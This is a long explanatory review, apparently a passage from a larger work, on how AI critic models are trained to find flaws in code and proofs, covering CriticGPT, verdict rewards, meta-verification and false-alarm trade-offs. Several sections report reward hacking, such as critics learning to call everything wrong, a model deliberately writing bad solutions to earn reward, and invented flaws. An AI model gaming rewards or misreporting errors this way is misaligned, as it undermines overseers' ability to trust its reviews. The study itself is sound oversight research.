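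The reviewers could see the correct answer next to the flawed one, which helped them find errors but also let them write things the critic has no way to know. If a reviewer writes "the answer should be 12" without saying why, a model that sees only the question and the flawed answer may learn to report errors it hasn't found.

### Critiques written by a stronger model

In 2023, the easiest way to get thousands of fluent critiques was to have GPT‑4 write them. For *Digital Socrates* (2023), crowdworkers rated 270 critiques GPT‑4 had written of other models' explanations and judged 92% of them good. In 81% of cases, GPT‑4 named a type of flaw that human annotators had also found.

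Lan and colleagues cite work in which a model with 13 billion parameters, trained on GPT‑4's critiques, came close to GPT‑4 at critiquing and beat a general model more than five times its size. But the critics they count as trained this way include Auto-J and UltraCM, the two models that scored lower on CriticBench than a program that always prints "wrong" would. Those two evidently learned the style of GPT‑4's critiques better than they learned to judge.

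A model trained to imitate critiques also learns their mistakes. *Training Language Models to Critique With Multi-agent Feedback* gives this as the reason for combining critiques from several models instead of relying on one. Combining them should help when the models make different mistakes, but it won't remove errors they share.

*CritiqueLLM* (Ke, Wen and colleagues, 2023) also found that critics trained on GPT‑4's critiques tended to write generic comments that could apply to almost any answer, especially when they had no correct answer to compare with. GPT‑4's own ratings of answers, like its grades of critiques, were less reliable without one, with their correlation with human ratings falling from 0.63 to 0.52.

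To address this, they had GPT‑4 critique other models' answers with a reference in view. The reference was GPT‑4's own answer to each question, corrected by hand where necessary. GPT‑4 then rewrote each critique to drop direct comparisons with the reference while keeping the specific details. This only partly solves the problem of reviewers who can see the answer, because a rewritten critique may still contain a fact that the critic couldn't have worked out for itself.

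Ke and colleagues also had GPT‑4 use two different methods to turn these critiques into comparisons of two answers, and discarded the 7.7% of cases in which the methods favored different answers. They took the low figure as a sign of good data. However, both methods start from the same critiques, so a mistake GPT‑4 made there would probably appear in both comparisons and pass the check.

### Bugs that a program makes and checks

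Training data for code critics can be made without labelers or a stronger model. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) started from MBPP, a public set of 974 short Python problems with correct solutions. They used a program to make altered copies of each solution, called mutants, with one change in each, such as swapping a plus for a minus, shifting a number by one, or dropping a condition. They kept a mutant only if it failed at least one hidden test and the original passed them all, which left 7,358 buggy programs from 726 problems.

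One of the problems asks for the nth term of a sequence that starts at a and grows by d each time. The correct solution returns a + (n − 1) × d, and one mutant returns a + (n − 2) × d. For a sequence that starts at 1 and grows by 2, the fifth term is 9, but the mutant returns 7. Bottman and Oblomkov asked their model for an input like this, which proves there is a bug, instead of a written critique. A program checked the input before the model received its reward.

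Mutating code and using tests to identify the bugs gives reliable labels with little effort, but it drops mutants whose faults the tests miss. Those resemble the bugs that labelers most need a critic to find. One-place changes also produce typos more than errors of understanding. For example, swapping an operator would not turn a correct check of the "/safedir" directory into one based on startswith(), because that mistake comes from treating a path as a string of characters. A failing input also doesn't show which line is wrong or why, so somebody still has to write the critique.

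Mutants can be made to match the mix of errors that people make. *What Bugs Do Prolog Students Write?* (2026) sorted the errors in students' programs in Prolog, a logic programming language, and then generated 16,000 mutants in similar proportions. For most types of error, the share among the mutants was within 2 percentage points of the share among the students' errors. The largest mismatch was in errors with the "cut", an operator that stops Prolog from looking for further solutions, which made up 6.9% of the students' bugs. The method works only if someone has already collected and sorted real errors, which takes the most work.

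Sources that rely on tests also limit the critic to work that a program can test. *ExecuCritic* (2026) describes a critic whose training depends on test results, so every training question needs a test that a computer can run. Requests to write documentation, or to reorganize code without changing what it does, don't come with such a test.

### Why the data must include sound answers

If every answer in the training data has a flaw, a model can do well by objecting to everything. Bottman and Oblomkov saw this happen when they trained a model on buggy programs alone. At the start, it called 66% of buggy test programs buggy and 80% of correct ones correct. After 30 training steps, it called all the buggy programs buggy and none of the correct ones correct. This was a single run, and the reward was higher for a proven bug than for the verdict "correct", but it's hard to see what would have reversed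 this without correct programs in the data.

Wang and colleagues found that Alpaca, a small general-purpose assistant they compared with their critic, tended to praise every answer, which is as useless as finding fault with every answer.

In their main experiments, Bottman and Oblomkov made half the training programs correct. Since each problem has one correct solution and about ten mutants, they repeated the correct solutions to even out the numbers. Their model therefore saw about 5,500 buggy programs but only 545 different correct ones. Saunders and colleagues also used an even split for artificial tasks such as adding six-digit numbers, where a program can check the answers.

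For open-ended work, sound answers are harder to obtain than flawed ones, because a labeler can introduce a flaw with one edit but must rule out every flaw to certify an answer as sound. Saunders and colleagues treated an answer as sound if no one reported a flaw in it. McAleese and colleagues included some unedited code with no known bugs, though it may have had undetected ones.

An even split of buggy and correct programs also makes a critic look more reliable than it will be in use. Before reinforcement learning, Bottman and Oblomkov's model flagged 66% of buggy programs and 20% of correct ones. If half the programs are buggy, 77% of its alarms are correct. If only one in ten is buggy, 27% are.

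## How is a critic trained?

The simplest way to train a critic is to have a language model imitate critiques that people have written. The developer shows the model a question and a flawed answer, then adjusts it to give the human critique a higher probability. For a question q, an answer a and a critique c, this supervised fine-tuning makes the following quantity small:

$$-\log P(c\mid q,a)$$

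Saunders and colleagues trained their 2022 critic by scoring it only on the words that labelers had written, not on how well it predicted the passage or the answer under review.

### One model for six tasks

The same model learned six tasks together. The table shows an example of each, using the story about King Steve and a summary that doesn't mention the story takes place in a video game.

| Task | What the model sees | What it should write |
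|---|---|---|
| Answer | Question | A summary that sets the story in a medieval kingdom |
| Detect flaws | Question, answer | Yes, the summary has a flaw |
| Critique | Question, answer | The summary should mention that the setting is a video game |
| Rate a critique | Question, answer, critique | Yes, the critique is valid and helpful |
| Revise with a critique | Question, answer, critique | A summary that sets the story in a medieval kingdom in Minecraft |
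| Revise without a critique | Question, answer | A better summary |

Five of the six tasks require an existing answer, and two of those five also require a critique, so the researchers trained in stages. For artificial problems such as adding six-digit numbers, where a program could generate the examples, they first trained a model to solve 100,000 problems. They then collected its answers and added 100,000 examples of detecting flaws and 50,000 critiques of the wrong answers.

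Saunders and colleagues used one model as both writer and critic because a separate writer might have knowledge that the critic lacked, and could then make mistakes that the critic couldn't catch. With a single model in both roles, they expected that the critic would also know about any mistake the writer "knows about".

OpenAI has since done something similar with its own code. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, a talk by Maja Trębacz, who designed the search step in CriticGPT, describes the practice (Trębacz, 2025). The same model, Codex, can both write and review code, and it reviews every change that OpenAI's programmers propose to the company's internal code. More than 80% of the developers' reactions to the reviews were positive, though a developer can like a review that misses a bug.

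Using the same model as both writer and critic does not help catch errors that the model cannot recognize. If a model has learned that `startswith()` is a safe way to check that a file is inside a directory, it will write the insecure check and then approve it.

The two yes-or-no tasks are also useful once training is over. The critique task always produces a critique, even of a perfect summary, so something has to decide whether to ask for one. Saunders and colleagues took the probabilities that the model gave to "Yes" and "No" when asked whether the answer had a flaw, and computed

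$$\frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes})+P(\text{No})}$$

If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6 and "No" a probability of 0.2, the score is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. The same calculation, applied to the question of whether a critique is helpful, helps decide whether to pass the critique on to a labeler.

Imitation is a limited way to teach a model to be right. The formula above penalizes an unexpected synonym as much as an equally unexpected wrong line number. Training on labels of its own critiques taught the model to rate critiques, but did not directly discourage it from writing bad ones.

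### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

McAleese and colleagues trained their critic with RLHF, the same way assistants are trained, but on critiques instead of answers. They sampled several critiques of each answer, had labelers rate them, and fitted a reward model to predict the order of the ratings.

Labelers gave each critique six ratings, but only the overall rating was used to train the reward model. The labelers' overall preferences therefore determined the balance between catching bugs and avoiding false claims.

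The total and average text lengths that McAleese and colleagues report imply that they trained on about 13,000 answers and 45,000 model-written critiques. That is little data for training a reward model, so they added comparisons of ordinary ChatGPT answers. They chose the mixture that made the reward model best at predicting ratings of critiques, which in practice meant using all the critique comparisons and as much ChatGPT data as their computing resources allowed.

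They then trained the critic against the reward model with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that makes outputs more likely when they score better than expected and limits how much each update can change the model. Every prompt in this stage asked for a critique. CriticGPT started from the same checkpoint (saved version of the model) as ChatGPT, and its fine-tuning used less computing power than ChatGPT's.

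A critic can earn this reward with claims that labelers don't check. In its review of the "/safedir" function, CriticGPT also objected that the code opened files only for reading, warning of "unintended vulnerabilities". But opening a file only for reading is safer, and the task had not asked for anything else. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that CriticGPT overstated the other issues in that code. A labeler who knows that the real bug is in the startswith() line may rate the critique highly for finding it, without checking its other claims carefully.

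### What the training bought

On ChatGPT code with natural errors, labelers preferred CriticGPT's critiques to ChatGPT's in 62.7% of comparisons. McAleese and colleagues give a 69% confidence interval of 59.6% to 65.8%; the more usual 95% interval would be roughly 57% to 69%. CriticGPT was clearly better, but labelers still preferred the critiques from ChatGPT, which had no special training in critique, more than a third of the time. OpenAI attributes part of the preference for CriticGPT to fewer nitpicks and false alarms.

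The 62.7% can't be attributed to reinforcement learning alone, because this version of CriticGPT also used search to choose among many candidate critiques. On the other hand, the ChatGPT model it was compared with had received much more training.

McAleese and colleagues also asked how much bigger ChatGPT would have to be to match CriticGPT without search. They trained critics and ChatGPT models of different sizes and measured how often each one missed inserted bugs. Larger models missed fewer, and critics missed fewer than ChatGPT models of the same size. By extending the ChatGPT trend, they estimated that ChatGPT would need about 30 times as much pre-training compute, the amount of calculation used in the first stage of training, to match CriticGPT.

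The result depends heavily on the slope of the trend. Suppose that each tenfold increase in compute improves a model's score by s, and that CriticGPT leads a ChatGPT of the same size by g. The compute multiplier is then

$$k=10^{\,g/s}$$

A multiplier of 30 means that g is about 1.5 times s. If the true slope is 20% shallower than the estimate, the multiplier becomes 70, and if it is 20% steeper, the multiplier becomes 17. The extrapolation also requires the slope to stay the same well beyond the measured range, since the researchers recorded the size of their models as a fraction of GPT‑4's compute. They themselves call the extrapolation naive.

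The choice of test matters even more. CriticGPT trained mostly on inserted bugs, and the estimate is also based on inserted bugs. On natural errors, the version without search could be less comprehensive than ordinary ChatGPT, so the same calculation there could give a multiplier below 1. A larger ChatGPT would also improve at many things besides finding bugs. The figure of 30 is mainly evidence that training on a few thousand inserted bugs made the model much better at finding inserted bugs.

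### Rewarding the right verdict

Human ratings of tens of thousands of critiques cost a lot. If the developer already has the correct answer to a question, a program can reward the critic without anyone reading what it wrote. The critic ends with a verdict v, "correct" or "wrong", and the program compares it with the truth z:

$$R=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } v=z\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

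Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout*, used a reward of this kind to train small models on mathematics. The models learned to solve problems and to critique solutions at the same time, earning 1 point for a correct solution and 0.7 for a correct verdict. The training used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of outputs and makes those that score above the group's average more likely.

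A critic can exploit this reward by giving the same verdict every time, as Bottman and Oblomkov's model learned to do. Yang and colleagues found that wrong solutions tended to outnumber right ones during training, which favors a critic that always answers "wrong". They tried two remedies.

One way to stop a critic from always giving the same verdict is to adjust its rewards. If a share ρ of the solutions is correct, the critic earns 0.35/ρ for a right verdict on a correct solution and 0.35/(1 − ρ) for a right verdict on a wrong one. With ρ = 0.2, these rewards are 1.75 and about 0.44, so a critic averages 0.35 whether it always says "correct" or always says "wrong". Another way is to balance the data by keeping one right and one wrong solution to each question and dropping questions where the attempts were all right or all wrong. Verdicts were right 74.9% of the time with neither change,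 77.4% with adjusted rewards and 78.6% with balanced data.

Yang and colleagues found that a model could also game the reward when they trained it only on critiques of solutions it had just written. Its solutions got worse, and it called them all incorrect. This earned reward because writing a wrong solution is easier than solving a hard problem, and calling a wrong solution incorrect is always the right verdict. They avoided this by rewarding correct solutions as well, or by using a fixed set of solutions collected in advance.

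Even with balanced data, a critic can earn reward by guessing. If a critic either knows whether a solution is right or flips a coin, it must know in about 57% of cases to be right 78.6% of the time. It guesses in the other 43%, and half of those guesses succeed, so about 27% of the rewarded critiques are lucky guesses. Training makes these more likely along with the sound ones. The true share could well be higher, since Tang and colleagues found a bad analysis in about a third of the critiques with a right verdict.

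In *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025), a model critiques every step of its own solution, but the reward depends only on its verdict on the final answer, because nobody has labeled the steps. This reward is meant to improve the earlier critiques too, much as rewarding right answers improves the reasoning that leads to them, but the analogy is weak. Yang and colleagues point out that flawed reasoning rarely reaches the right answer to an open-ended problem, whereas a verdict has only two possible values, so a flawed critique can easily reach the right one. A model could approve every intermediate step without examining it and lose no reward, provided its final verdict was right.

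Yang and colleagues therefore also rewarded the critic when a revision based on its critique was correct. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) and *ReCrit* (2026) also use this signal.

Some critics give a score instead of a verdict. *ProCrit* (2026) describes one that reviews another model's judgment of whether an image and its text are sarcastic. It gives a score s of up to 1, and part of its reward is

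$$R_{\text{align}}=\begin{cases}s-1 & \text{if the judgment is right}\\ 1-s & \text{if the judgment is wrong}\end{cases}$$

The designers wanted scores that reflect how reliable a judgment is, but this formula does not encourage the critic to give them. If the critic believes the judgment is wrong with probability w, its expected reward is (1 − s)(2w − 1), which is highest at s = 0 when w is above one half and at s = 1 when w is below. A critic that is 60% sure the judgment is wrong therefore does best with the same score, 0, as one that is 99% sure.

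### Checking whether the flaws are real

None of these rewards depends on whether the flaws the critic names are real. Bottman and Oblomkov could check this by running a program on the input their model proposed, but few kinds of work can be checked this way. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) faced this problem in *DeepSeekMath-V2* with mathematical proofs, which often have no final answer to check against.

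The team, at the Chinese company DeepSeek, collected 17,503 contest problems and had a model write proofs. Mathematicians then gave a sample of the proofs a score s of 1 if the proof was complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it had minor errors or gaps, and 0 if it had a fatal flaw. The critic, which they call a verifier, learned to list the problems in a proof and end with its own score s′. Its reward was

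$$R=R_{\text{format}}\cdot\big(1-|s'-s|\big)$$

R_format is 1 if the output has the required layout and 0 otherwise. A verifier can always earn at least half the reward by answering 0.5 every time, because that answer is never more than half a point off.

Shao and colleagues were more concerned about invented flaws. Suppose a proof is invalid because it divides by a quantity that could be zero, but the verifier instead reports that the proof skips the case n = 1, which it actually covers. If the verifier scores the proof 0, it receives the full reward even though its criticism is false.

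To prevent this, they trained a second model to review the verifier's reports. Mathematicians had rated a set of those reports 0, 0.5 or 1, according to whether the flaws existed and justified the score, and the second model learned to predict their ratings. They call this step meta-verification. The rating, R_meta, then became a factor in the verifier's reward:

$$R=R_{\text{format}}\cdot\big(1-|s'-s|\big)\cdot R_{\text{meta}}$$

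Because the reward terms are multiplied, a verifier that gives the right score for an invented reason gets no reward if the second model detects that the reason was invented. If the terms were averaged, the verifier would still get part of the reward. On proofs held out from training, the average rating of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its proof scores stayed as accurate as before.

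But the second model both produced those ratings and supplied the reward, so the ratings would also have risen if the verifier had learned to write false claims that the second model accepts. Ratings by mathematicians who had not helped train either model would be better evidence.

The new reward also allows the critic to miss errors. If a proof has two fatal flaws, naming either one justifies a score of 0, so the critic can omit the other without the second model marking the report down. This may not matter for grading the proof, but someone who wants to repair it needs to know about both.

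The checking step also let DeepSeek label new proofs without mathematicians. For each proof, the verifier wrote many reports, and the second model voted several times on each report that claimed a flaw. If enough reports with the lowest score passed the vote, the proof received that score. If no report claiming a flaw passed, the proof counted as fully correct. Unclear cases went to mathematicians or were dropped from the dataset. Writing many reports helps catch subtle flaws. If one report catches a flaw 10% of the time, 20 independent reports will catch it at least once 88% of the time.

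However, reports from the same model are not independent, and a proof still gets a perfect score if the verifier never notices its flaw. In the last two rounds of training, these automatic labels replaced human ones entirely. Shao and colleagues say their checks showed good agreement with experts but don't give a figure.

### Comparing a critique with a list of points

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, trained a model that reads two answers, writes a critique comparing them and picks the better one. The reward for the critique comes from a pair of helper models. One lists the points that a good critique of these two answers should make. The other marks each point as covered, missing or misstated. If m points are covered, u are missing and e are misstated, the critique's score is

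$$q=\frac{2m}{2m+u+2e}$$

A critique that covers three points, misses one and misstates one has a q of 6/9, or 0.67. The model receives a reward of 1 + λq if it picks the answer that people preferred, where λ sets how much the critique counts, and 0 otherwise. Li and colleagues reward the critique's quality only when the choice is right, because rewarding a good critique of a wrong choice could encourage the model to collect points without choosing well.

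This reward has the opposite weakness to DeepSeek's. It penalizes a critique for missing points on the list, but penalizes false claims only if they contradict one of those points. This favors long critiques that make many claims, since they are likely to cover more of the points.

The lists are also less reliable for most of the training data. Only 12,000 of the 60,000 pairs of answers came with a human critique, which a larger model, Qwen3.7‑Max, turned into a list. For the other 48,000, the list-writing model trained on whether critiques that ended in the right choice scored higher against its lists. This signal is weaker because a list of reasons to like the winning answer could do well even if some of the reasons were poor.

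When every critique in a group ends in the wrong choice, all of them earn 0 and the model can't learn from them through GRPO. In that case, Li and colleagues gave the model one of its failed critiques with the list of points and the marks, but not the right choice, and had it try again. If the new attempt chose correctly, it replaced the failed one.

### Critics trained since late 2025

*Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on its own critiques. The model solved mathematics problems and critiqued its solutions, and was then fine-tuned on the critiques whose verdicts matched the known answers. Like the verdict reward, this filter lets through lucky guesses. In a second stage, a stronger model such as GPT‑4o rewarded each full response with a score from 0 to 10 for the quality of its self-checking. The scoring instructions put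 truthfulness first and asked for heavy penalties for invented errors, but here too the grader can penalize only the invented errors it notices.

The table compares this work with the three other projects.

| Project | Starting model | Training data | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues | A fine-tuned DeepSeek‑V3.2‑Exp | Scored proofs for contest problems, plus rated reports | Rating of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96 |
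| Wang and colleagues | DeepSeek‑R1‑Distill‑Qwen‑7B | The model's own filtered critiques, then about 17,000 mathematics problems | Solved 65.1% of problems on four tests, up from 58.5% |
| Yang and colleagues | Qwen2.5‑7B | 1,339 critiques from GPT‑5, then about 16,000 mathematics problems | Verdicts right 78.6% of the time, where guessing gives 50% |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen3‑4B and Gemma3‑12B | 12,000 pairs of answers with human critiques, 48,000 without | Beat earlier training methods on seven benchmarks for judging answers |

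Only the first result measures whether the critic's claims are true, and it relies on a model to judge them. The others count solved problems, correct verdicts and correct choices, which can all increase even if the critic's explanations stay poor.

Wang and colleagues tried to measure the self-checking itself by counting words that signal it and calculating the share that appeared in correct solutions. That share rose from 0.38 to 0.54 for the model in the table. But it would rise whenever the model solved more problems, even if self-checking contributed nothing.

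Saunders and colleagues trained one model to both produce answers and critique them in 2022, and experiments by Yang and colleagues offer some support for this approach. Their 7-billion-parameter model judged solutions correctly 78.6% of the time after joint training, compared with 73.8% after training on critiques alone. It also solved 59.3% of the test problems, compared with 56.7% after training only on solutions. Their smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, also improved with joint training, but its judgments were correct only 59.6% of the time. Joint training took longer to reach its best performance, and the researchers tested it only on mathematics and on models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

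## How are missed errors traded against false alarms?

The easiest way to make a critic catch more bugs is to let it claim more of them. McAleese and colleagues found throughout their work on CriticGPT that critiques with more claims were more likely to catch a known bug. Longer critiques also contained more nitpicks and false alarms, and models that invented bugs more often were more likely to catch real ones.

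Suppose a critic could make five comments on a program, with chances of 90%, 60%, 40%, 20% and 10% of describing a real flaw. If it writes only the first two, the labeler can expect 1.5 real flaws and 0.5 false alarms. If it writes all five, the labeler can expect 2.2 real flaws and 2.8 false alarms. Each extra comment is less likely to be right, but leaving out the third means missing a real flaw 40% of the time.

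McAleese and colleagues found that human labelers made fewer comments when they wrote critiques without a model's help. The researchers think this tendency to stop early was the main reason the labelers missed so many inserted bugs, ahead of gaps in their knowledge and the difficulty of the bugs. The labelers' critiques also contained far fewer nitpicks and false alarms than the models' critiques, so comparing the two only on bugs caught favors the models.

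### When most alarms are false

The harm from false alarms depends on how many of them labelers have to read, which depends on how common real flaws are, as with Bottman and Oblomkov's model. For example, again with invented rates, a critic might review 1,000 answers and flag 80% of the flawed ones and 20% of the sound ones.

| | 10% of answers flawed | 50% of answers flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed answers flagged | 80 of 100 | 400 of 500 |
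| Sound answers flagged | 180 of 900 | 100 of 500 |
| Alarms that are right | 80 of 260 (31%) | 400 of 500 (80%) |
| Flawed answers missed | 20 | 100 |

The critic is equally good in both columns. When only 10% of the answers are flawed, there are nine sound answers for every flawed one, so a modest false-alarm rate produces more false alarms than real ones. If a share π of the answers is flawed, and the critic flags a share h of the flawed answers and a share f of the sound ones, the share of alarms that are right is

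$$\frac{\pi h}{\pi h+(1-\pi)f}$$

For 80% of the alarms to be right when 10% of answers are flawed, f would have to fall from 20% to about 2%.

Now suppose the developer makes the critic raise fewer alarms, so that it flags 50% of flawed answers and 5% of sound ones. If 100 of 1,000 answers are flawed, it raises 95 alarms, of which 50 are right. If a labeler needs 10 minutes to check an alarm, finding each flaw takes 19 minutes, compared with 33 minutes for the original critic. But the original critic finds 30 more flaws. Finding them means checking 165 more alarms, which takes 55 minutes per additional flaw. Whether the extra checking is worthwhile depends on the harm an unnoticed flaw would do. It still takes much less time than unaided review. At the 50 minutes that contractors spent on each CriticGPT critique, reviewing all 1,000 answers would take more than eight hours per flaw, even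 if the contractors missed nothing.

Open-source maintainers have already faced this problem. *Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) reports that curl, a widely used file-transfer tool, stopped offering rewards for bug reports after AI-generated submissions pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5%. At that rate, maintainers were reading more than 19 unconfirmed reports for each confirmed one.

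### Choosing the length after training

Reinforcement learning had made CriticGPT cautious. Its claims were more often right than ChatGPT's, but it left more out. McAleese and colleagues wanted to be able to adjust this balance without training the critic again, so they added a search procedure called Force Sampling Beam Search. It works like this:

1. The system forces the critic to quote a passage from the answer, which commits the critic to commenting on something. The researchers call such a passage a highlight.
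2. The critic writes four different continuations from that point.
3. The reward model scores the resulting critiques, and the system keeps the best two.
4. The system forces each of the two survivors to quote another passage, and the process repeats until there have been four rounds.

The first round produces four critiques, and each of the other three rounds produces eight, for a total of 28. The system then picks the critique with the highest value of

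$$r+\lambda n$$

where r is the reward model's score, n is the number of highlights, and λ is a length modifier that the developer sets. Suppose that a critique with two highlights scores 1.2 and one with five highlights scores 0.8. With λ = 0 the system picks the short one. With λ = 0.2 the scores become 1.6 and 1.8, and it picks the long one.

Forcing the critic to highlight passages would, by itself, fill critiques with padding, because the critic must comment on each highlighted passage even if nothing is wrong with it. The reward model is meant to filter out this padding, but its ability to do so is limited by the labelers it learned from, who may not have checked every claim. The search results also depend on the critic, since using ChatGPT with the same reward models worked less well.

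McAleese and colleagues tried four values of λ, chosen to match the 10th, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the lengths of critiques produced in the search. On code with natural errors, as the average number of highlights rose from about two to about five, the critiques became more comprehensive, but more of them contained a nitpick or a false alarm. The standard version of CriticGPT uses the 50th percentile and writes four highlights on average. Labelers working with CriticGPT achieved a better trade-off than CriticGPT alone did at any of the four settings.

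McAleese and colleagues don't know which balance of missed errors and false alarms is best for RLHF, because training a separate assistant on labels collected at each setting was impractical. The answer probably depends on how labelers handle false alarms. Long critiques are best if labelers check each claim and can easily discard the false ones, but if they believe what they read, false alarms lead to wrong labels. The researchers describe the rate of nitpicks and false alarms as "still quite high" even with search.

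### How a reward sets the bar

The reward used in training also decides how sure a critic must be before it claims a flaw, often without anyone having chosen the level. In Bottman and Oblomkov's experiments, the verdict "correct" always pays b, even when the program has a bug, to imitate tests that miss it. The verdict "buggy" pays r if the input that the model supplies makes the program fail, and nothing otherwise. If the input works with probability p, claiming a bug earns pr on average, so it is the better choice when

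$$p>\frac{b}{r}$$

If the reward for a proven bug is twice the reward for "correct", the critic should claim a bug when it has more than a 50% chance of proving it. If the reward for a proven bug is four times as large, the threshold is 25%. If the two rewards are equal, the critic should claim a bug only if it is certain it can prove it.

The same reasoning applies to rewards for right verdicts. When every right verdict earns 1 point, the critic does best to object when an answer is more than 50% likely to be wrong. Yang and colleagues' adjusted rewards, which give more points for whichever verdict is right less often, move this threshold to the share of training solutions that are wrong. If 80% are wrong, the critic should object only when the chance of an error is above 80%. It therefore objects whenever the evidence makes an error likelier than average. If it did the same where only 10%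 of answers are flawed, it would object to any answer more than 10% likely to be wrong, and most of its objections could easily be false alarms.

Bottman and Oblomkov tested whether training follows the rule p > b/r. They used two small code models, logic puzzles with a similar reward, and grade-school mathematics problems on which the model could earn a sure reward by answering "I don't know". Under the rule, a model should keep trying to prove bugs when pr/b is above 1 and learn to call everything correct when it is below 1. In seven sets of runs, no run above 1 ended with the model taking the sure reward nearly every time. Both code models collapsed into calling everything correct at 0.95 but not at 2.00, so the turning point for code could be anywhere between. One of them could prove 73.5% of bugs before reinforcement learning, so by the rule the reward for a proven bug must be at least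 1.36 times the reward for "correct".

Training also moves the threshold, because a model that earns reward only for inputs that work gets better at finding them. On the easier logic puzzles, four runs started at a ratio of 0.95, where the model should have given up on the harder claim. In all four, the model at first made that claim much less often, then recovered as the success rate of its claims rose from 77% to about 86%. In four comparison runs, reward was given at random with the same average at the start, so getting better earned nothing, and the rate of harder claims collapsed in all four.

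Early in training, learning to label correct programs as correct also makes the critic more likely to label buggy programs as correct. At a ratio of 1.25, one code model labeled only 26% of buggy programs as buggy after ten training steps, and that rate was still recovering when training ended. Training on buggy programs alone removed the early drop, but that run ended with the model labeling every program as buggy.

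Beyond some point, raising the reward for proven bugs makes the critic flag more correct code. At a ratio of 2, the two code models called 79% and 78% of correct programs correct after 100 steps, about the same as before training. At a ratio of 3, they called only 45% and 52% correct, while they flagged 93% and 87% of the buggy programs. At those rates, the first model would raise about 588 alarms on 1,000 programs of which 10% are buggy, and 16% of the alarms would be right. Each code result at these ratios comes from a single run of a small model, but the researchers had calculated from measurements made before training that false alarms would start to increase at a ratio of about 2.2.

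The researchers suggest starting with a high reward, so that the model learns to prove bugs, and then lowering it. On the harder logic puzzles, models trained this way still made the harder claim in at least 67% of the cases that called for it. At the same ratio, models trained on the low reward from the start did so in 4% to 15% of those cases. They did not try this schedule on code.

### Models that repair sound code

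A model that rewrites a correct program to fix it has in effect raised a false alarm. In *PreciseCoder*, Zhan, Chai and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens by asking models to fix 1,512 bug-free programs. Some of the models had trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded them only when the final program passed its tests.

| Model | Correct programs left alone | Correct programs broken |
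|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5‑4B, before training | 30.6% | 19.3% |
| Qwen3.5‑4B, rewarded for passing tests | 19.3% | 17.8% |
| Qwen3.5‑4B, PreciseCoder | 48.0% | 13.5% |
| Qwen3.6‑27B, before training | 31.1% | 15.5% |
| Qwen3.6‑27B, rewarded for passing tests | 26.9% | 12.6% |
| Qwen3.6‑27B, PreciseCoder | 45.8% | 11.1% |
| DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro | 31.0% | 13.4% |
| GPT‑5.6 Sol | 48.0% | 9.3% |

Training on tests alone made the models more likely to change correct code. Every program in the training data had a bug, and training did not penalize unnecessary edits as long as the program still passed the tests.

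PreciseCoder adds a second reward for the quality of the edits, measured by an F1 score. Recall is the share of bugs that the model repaired, and precision is roughly the share of edited lines that the repair needed. For example, a three-line function for the nth term of a sequence might contain (n − 2) where it should have (n − 1). A model that changes only that line has a precision of 1. A model that rewrites all three lines has a precision of about a third and an F1 score of 0.5, although its program passes the same tests.

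This training included no correct programs either, yet the models became better at leaving such programs unchanged. Among the models that Zhan and colleagues trained, those that made fewer unnecessary edits to buggy code also left more correct programs unchanged (correlation 0.87). The researchers also found that adding correct programs to the training data made the edits to buggy ones more precise.

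Asking a model to fix a program implies that something is wrong with it, so these figures may overstate how often the models would object if asked a neutral question. Many of the changes were harmless. GPT‑5.6 Sol altered 52% of the correct programs but broke only 9.3%. In a critique, a harmless but unnecessary change would be a nitpick, which still takes time to read. GPT‑5.6 Sol also repaired more buggy programs than any other model in the comparison, so being good at fixing bugs did not stop it from changing correct code.

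### Filtering comments before anyone reads them

A developer can also leave the critic unchanged and have another model decide which of its comments people see. McAleese and colleagues tried a simple version of this with their reward model. When they prioritized the answers whose critiques the reward model scored highest, they were more likely to catch a problem and saw fewer false alarms.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptRM*, built a dedicated filter from about 75,000 comments that a model had made on code at a large internet company. Developers could accept, reject or ignore each comment. The ignored comments were hard to use because busy developers ignore good comments as well as bad ones. The researchers trained six versions of the filter, mixing a different share of ignored comments, from 0% to 50%, into each version's examples of good comments. Versions trained with a larger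 share were less likely to block a comment.

The researchers then used a small set of comments labeled by senior engineers to find the combination of versions that blocked the most bad comments for each good comment lost. They required the combination to block at least 40% of bad comments, since otherwise a filter that blocked almost nothing could have scored best. They used this combination to relabel all the comments, then trained the final filter on the new labels.

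The table gives results on 1,000 comments about open-source code, half of them good. The last column follows from the other two.

| Filter | Bad comments blocked | Good comments lost | Share of remaining comments that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted to filter | 71.0% | 46.4% | 65% |
| Trained on developers' raw reactions | 78.0% | 39.2% | 73% |
| ConceptRM, majority vote | 56.8% | 18.0% | 65% |
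| ConceptRM, unanimous vote | 42.4% | 9.6% | 61% |

With the majority vote, ConceptRM left as clean a set of comments as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did and blocked far fewer good ones. The filter trained on raw reactions left the cleanest set, but it blocked nearly two in every five good comments. Yu and colleagues prefer the unanimous vote. They argue that blocking a good comment does much more harm than letting a bad one through, because the blocked comment may have pointed out a serious bug that then reaches users.

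With 100 expert labels and a unanimous vote, the relabeling turned 70% of the comments that developers had rejected into examples of good ones. A comment kept its bad label only if every version in the combination agreed. This rule favored relabeling comments as good, so the 70% figure doesn't measure how often the developers were wrong.

Another approach is to check each comment against the code. *HalluJudge* (Tantithamthavorn, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested this at the software company Atlassian. A comment counted as hallucinated if the changed lines didn't support every claim in it. In the paper's example, a programmer changes how a function fetches a user's record so that the program doesn't have to wait for the result. The model warns that the change is open to SQL injection, an attack that inserts commands into a database query, but the change doesn't touch any query. The best version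 of the checker scored 0.85 on F1, and the average cost was less than one cent per comment. Its judgments matched developers' reactions to the comments about 67% of the time.

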